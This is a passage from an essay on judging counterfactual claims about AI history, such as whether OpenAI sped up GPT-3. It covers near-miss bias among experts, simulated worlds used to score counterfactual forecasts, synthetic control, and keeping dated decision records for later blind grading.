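A smaller change avoids the problem. In 2020, some people at OpenAI wanted to take smaller steps than GPT-3. Had they won the argument, the same people would have held the same jobs, and GPT-3 would almost certainly have come later. This conclusion is much safer, but it is about one training run and hardly bears on whether founding the company was a good idea. The historian Paul Schroeder complained that major counterfactuals change too much and minor ones too little. Levy thinks he exaggerated, since small changes, such as a close election or an assassination, can have large results, but the complaint seems about right for OpenAI.

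The claim that other companies needed OpenAI to show them the way can be partly checked. If it is true, Google's files should contain few serious proposals for a model of GPT-3's size from before May 2020 and many from soon after. Many rejected proposals from 2019 would suggest that the idea was already common and lacked only management approval. Lawsuits have made OpenAI's early emails public, so these files may become public too. The claim also relies on the general principle that large companies wait for someone else to prove an expensive idea. Google's launch of Bard after ChatGPT fits that principle, but it is a weak independent test because it involves the same company only a few years later.

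Then there are the streetcars. Suppose that in each year from 2020, there was a fixed chance that some other group would have built such a model:

| Yearly chance that another group builds it | Average wait | Still no model after 3 years | Still no model after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 51% | 21% |
| 40% | 2.5 years | 22% | 3% |
| 60% | 1.7 years | 6% | 0.2% |

A seven-year delay would require the yearly chance to have been well below 20%, and to have stayed there while the training run got much cheaper. A delay of one to three years doesn't require such unusual assumptions.

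The effects of the delay are much less certain. Someone might argue that without OpenAI, GPT-3 would have come later, which would have delayed a popular chatbot, which would have delayed the spending boom, which would have delayed AGI. If each step has an 80% chance of being right given the one before, the whole argument has a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance of holding. The conclusion could still be true if the argument fails, because AGI might have come later without OpenAI for some other reason. Overall, the rules support a modest version of the claim, that a model like GPT-3 would probably have appeared later, most likely by one to three years, unless OpenAI's team had ended up together at Google and been free to choose their own work.

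### Almost right

These rules only help people who apply them evenly, and there is good reason to doubt that experts do. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, the psychologist recalls the American debate on the Soviet Union before Mikhail Gorbachev. Liberals feared Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviets back towards Stalinism. Conservatives thought America could contain the Soviet system but that the system would not change. Nobody expected reforms as radical as Gorbachev's. Yet afterwards, virtually everyone felt they had been right in some way, and conservatives said their pressure had forced the change.

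Tetlock studied this habit among specialists in world politics in the 1990s. He asked some about moments when history might easily have gone another way, and went back to others whose forecasts had failed. The specialists tended to reject claims that history had nearly turned out differently when those claims threatened their explanation of the past, but to accept such claims when they helped defend a failed forecast. For example, someone who had predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would stay in power could say that the coup of August 1991 had almost succeeded. Both tendencies were stronger in specialists who scored high on a questionnaire about "need for closure", a preference for firm answers over ambiguity.

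The study doesn't show that these people were wrong about any particular near miss. Someone with good evidence for a theory *should* be harder to convince that events nearly contradicted it. And "it almost happened" can be a perfectly good defence. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and a rival gives it 20%, and suppose their views also imply different chances of a near miss:

| Outcome | Chance on the forecaster's view | Chance on the rival's view | Likelihood ratio |
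|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| It nearly happens | 12% | 16% | 0.75 |
| It comes nowhere near | 8% | 64% | 0.125 |

A real near miss should lower the forecaster's odds against the rival by only a quarter, while a clear miss should lower them by seven-eighths. Because that difference is large, the forecaster shouldn't decide afterwards what counts as near.

Both critics and defenders of OpenAI can find near misses in the history of AI that support their view. A critic will readily accept that DeepMind nearly hired the founding team away, because this suggests the company was an avoidable accident, but will be slower to accept that Google nearly released a chatbot before ChatGPT, because this suggests OpenAI made little difference. Defenders have the opposite preferences. Neither event is well documented, and a fair judge would demand the same standard of evidence for both.

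Forecasters also commonly defend a failed forecast by saying that only the timing was off. Jones could have said this about his forecast of models 100 times larger than GPT-3, but he admitted the mistake instead. The defence has some merit when a forecast was mainly about a mechanism, but the date also mattered to people making plans. A researcher who dropped other work in 2020 because they expected such a model within 18 months would have made a mistake, even though the model eventually came. A forecaster who wants to use this defence could say in advance how late an event can be before the forecast counts as wrong.

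### Worlds that can run twice

Nobody can score a counterfactual about real history, even if its author follows the rules carefully. But in a simulation, an experimenter can go back to a saved point, change one thing and let events run again. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, used this idea in its FOCUS programme, which it describes in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*.

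IARPA was interested in the lessons that intelligence analysts draw from failures. A review might conclude that analysts would have avoided an error if they had double-checked their assumptions or considered more hypotheses. That conclusion is a claim about what would have happened, and if it is false, analysts will learn the wrong lesson. IARPA says that no systematic research had been done on how to improve such claims, and that studies in several fields had found best practices based on experience to be generally ineffective.

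Hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations. One set of rounds used *Civilization V*, a strategy game in which players build up rival nations over thousands of years, and another used a form of chess in which players can't see all of their opponent's pieces. The organisers always asked how things would have gone if a certain player had acted differently on a certain date, and they could then look up the answer.

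IARPA says the programme helped analysts to answer such questions correctly, but its summary gives no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. In a competition where small teams analysed simulated games by a structured procedure, the best way to combine their answers was to use several estimates from each person, which did better than giving more weight to people who had performed well before. A judge who estimates OpenAI's effect at two years could easily apply this by setting the figure aside, thinking of reasons why it might be wrong, estimating again and taking the average. Averaging helps only when the two estimates are wrong in different ways, so it would not correct a mistake that the judge makes both times.

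More recent work uses AI systems as forecasters. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free game modelled on the *Civilization* series. A forecaster reads a report on the state of the game and answers questions about what will happen next, and the game then continues until the answers are known. The same set-up can produce pairs of worlds that differ by one intervention, so that causal questions have a right answer. It can also produce many examples of rare disasters, which happen too seldom in real history for anyone to practise forecasting them.

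In these games, the forecasters broadly know the rules. The American defence research agency DARPA tried something closer to real social science in a project called Ground Truth. *Does big data serve policy? Not without context* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes four simulated societies whose designers hid the causal rules from separate teams of researchers, who then collected data and ran experiments to work them out.

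Simulations also show why we can learn so little from a single history. Suppose that a technology arrives at turn 140 on average in games with a certain lab and at turn 152 in games without it, and that luck varies the date with a standard deviation of about 20 turns in each set. After 100 games of each kind, an experimenter can be confident that the lab makes the technology arrive sooner on average. But if we pick one game from each set at random, the technology will arrive sooner in the game without the lab about a third of the time. So even a correct estimate of the effect of founding OpenAI would be a range of possible effects, and the actual effect might have had the opposite sign from the average.

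Most of this does not carry over to real history. A game's designers decide which things can matter, and a player cannot invent something they left out. But a list of possible moves drawn up in 2015 would have missed the ones that turned out to matter, because the transformer did not exist yet. Players also get feedback, so people who guess wrong about fifty saved games can learn to guess better. Someone with a mistaken idea of what Google would have done in 2020 may never have it corrected. Perhaps people who do well in the games also do well on questions like *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, the title of Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021). That is a reasonable guess, but nobody can test it directly because such questions have no answer key.

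### A stand-in built from other cases

Economists use a method called synthetic control to estimate a counterfactual from real data when only one place has changed its policy. A well-known study compared cigarette sales in California after the state's 1988 tobacco programme with sales in a blend of other states.

Imagine that one state taxes sugary drinks and its neighbours do not. The economist first collects several years of figures from before the tax, for the taxed state and for the others. No single neighbour looks quite like the taxed state, so the next step is to find a weighted mixture that does. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The mixture then continues after the tax, and the gap between it and the real state is the estimated effect:

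effect = Y(taxed state) − [w₁·Y(A) + w₂·Y(B) + w₃·Y(C)]

With invented figures, in litres per person per year:

| | State A | State B | State C | Stand-in (60% A, 40% B) | Taxed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years before | 120 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 years before | 115 | 70 | 99 | 97 | 97 |
| 1 year before | 110 | 65 | 104 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 year after | 110 | 60 | 108 | 90 | 84 |
| 2 years after | 105 | 60 | 112 | 87 | 78 |

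State C gets no weight because consumption there was going up. In the taxed state, consumption fell by 14 litres, from 92 to 78. Judging by the stand-in, the tax accounts for 9 of those litres, and the other 5 would have gone anyway. Comparing the taxed state only with its own past would attribute all 14 to the tax.

To check whether the 9-litre gap could be chance, the economist repeats the procedure for each untaxed state, pretending that it had passed the tax. If there are 39 untaxed states and none shows as large a gap, the taxed state ranks first out of 40, which would happen by luck 2.5% of the time.

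This works because there are many states, they have long records, and a tax in one of them has little effect on what people drink in the others. If people cross the border to buy cheaper drinks, the neighbours' sales go up and the tax looks more effective than it was. A mixture with positive weights also stays within the range of the cases that went into it, which is a useful restraint. PoliSciData's *When History Misleads* describes work by Gary King and Langche Zeng on counterfactuals far outside the observed data, where the answer depends mostly on the researcher's choice of model.

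An economist would find it hard to build a stand-in for a world without OpenAI, because OpenAI may have changed the pace of AI worldwide and there is no second world to compare with ours. Other labs make a poor comparison because they read OpenAI's papers, matched its salaries and copied its products. If OpenAI brought every lab to GPT-3's level two years sooner, a comparison between labs would show no effect, since all of them would have moved together.

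Other fields of technology, such as speech recognition, image recognition and robotics, are also poor comparisons for language models. The boom in language models drew people and chips away from some of these fields and gave others new methods. Even if some mixture of them matched progress in language models before 2015, the match would mean little, because the later rise came from a kind of model that did not exist yet.

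Synthetic control could still help with smaller questions about AI. If one American state requires developers to report safety incidents and others do not, an economist could compare the number of AI start-ups or job adverts there with a weighted average from other states. The method would be much less useful for estimating the effect on model safety, because a company usually sells the same model in every state.

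### Writing it down beforehand

Nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened if people had chosen differently in 2015, so the easiest improvement is to leave better evidence for those who will judge today's decisions. A useful record would be dated and include the reasons for the decision, the probabilities the decision-maker gave to the main outcomes, and the options they rejected.

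A written record of a decision should also say what the decider would do if the chosen option were not available. The verdict on Anthropic switched between favorable and unfavorable depending on whether its founders would otherwise have stayed at OpenAI or left frontier work. If each of them had written in December 2020, "If we can't raise the money, I'll probably stay for another year", a judge would have more than a guess about what the founders themselves would have done. This evidence would be imperfect, because people often don't do what they say they would, and founders can't predict what an unknown competitor will do. Levy likewise values documents that show what leaders intended to do under various contingencies, but warns historians to read them critically.

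Intelligence work shows most clearly why it helps to list rejected options. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, critics blamed American agencies for failing to share what they knew. Wider sharing makes it easier to connect scattered clues but also makes each leak more damaging, as WikiLeaks showed in 2010. After either kind of failure, the opposite policy looks obviously right. A record that named both risks would at least show whether the agency had weighed them.

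There is less evidence for such records than one might expect. They guard against false memories, but the study of conference presenters found no sign that they make people less sure that an outcome was bound to happen. Thinking through alternatives seems more promising. Levy cites research by Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow in which people who considered other ways history might have gone became somewhat less deterministic about it, though some bias remained. So the list of rejected options may help more than the probabilities, if the judge reads it.

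A stronger remedy is to have someone grade the decision without knowing how it turned out. This deals with both hindsight bias and outcome bias, because the grader has no outcome to ignore. But the grader also loses any fair evidence the outcome would have given about what the decider knew and did not write down. An organisation could get some of both benefits by using two groups of graders, one that knows the outcome and one that doesn't. If the first group gave a decision 8 out of 10 and the second gave it 5, the organisation would know how much of the praise depended on the result, and could ask the first group what the result had taught them.

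It is too late to do this for the decision to found OpenAI, because everyone qualified to grade it has heard of ChatGPT and would recognize the company in the emails even if the names were changed. AI models might seem to offer a way around this, because a model's information is limited to its training data. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, runs a test called "pastcasting" in which AI agents predict events that have already happened. For each of the 1,907 questions in the third edition, the agents can search only a set of tens of thousands of web pages collected before the answer was known.

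It is hard, however, to keep a model's training data free of the outcome. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* reports that an earlier edition of its test was safe to use with models trained on data from before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose data ran to January 2026, had to be left out because it showed signs of having been trained on the answers. Every leading model has been trained on a great deal of text about what became of OpenAI. A model trained only on text from before December 2015 would have no information about the outcome, but it would be a far weaker judge, and it could grade only the founders' reasoning, not their effect on the world.

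Blind grading is much easier for decisions whose results nobody knows yet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, and no one can say how that will turn out. A few outsiders with access to the company's reasons could grade the decision now, write down what they think OpenAI would have done otherwise, and seal both until the results are known.
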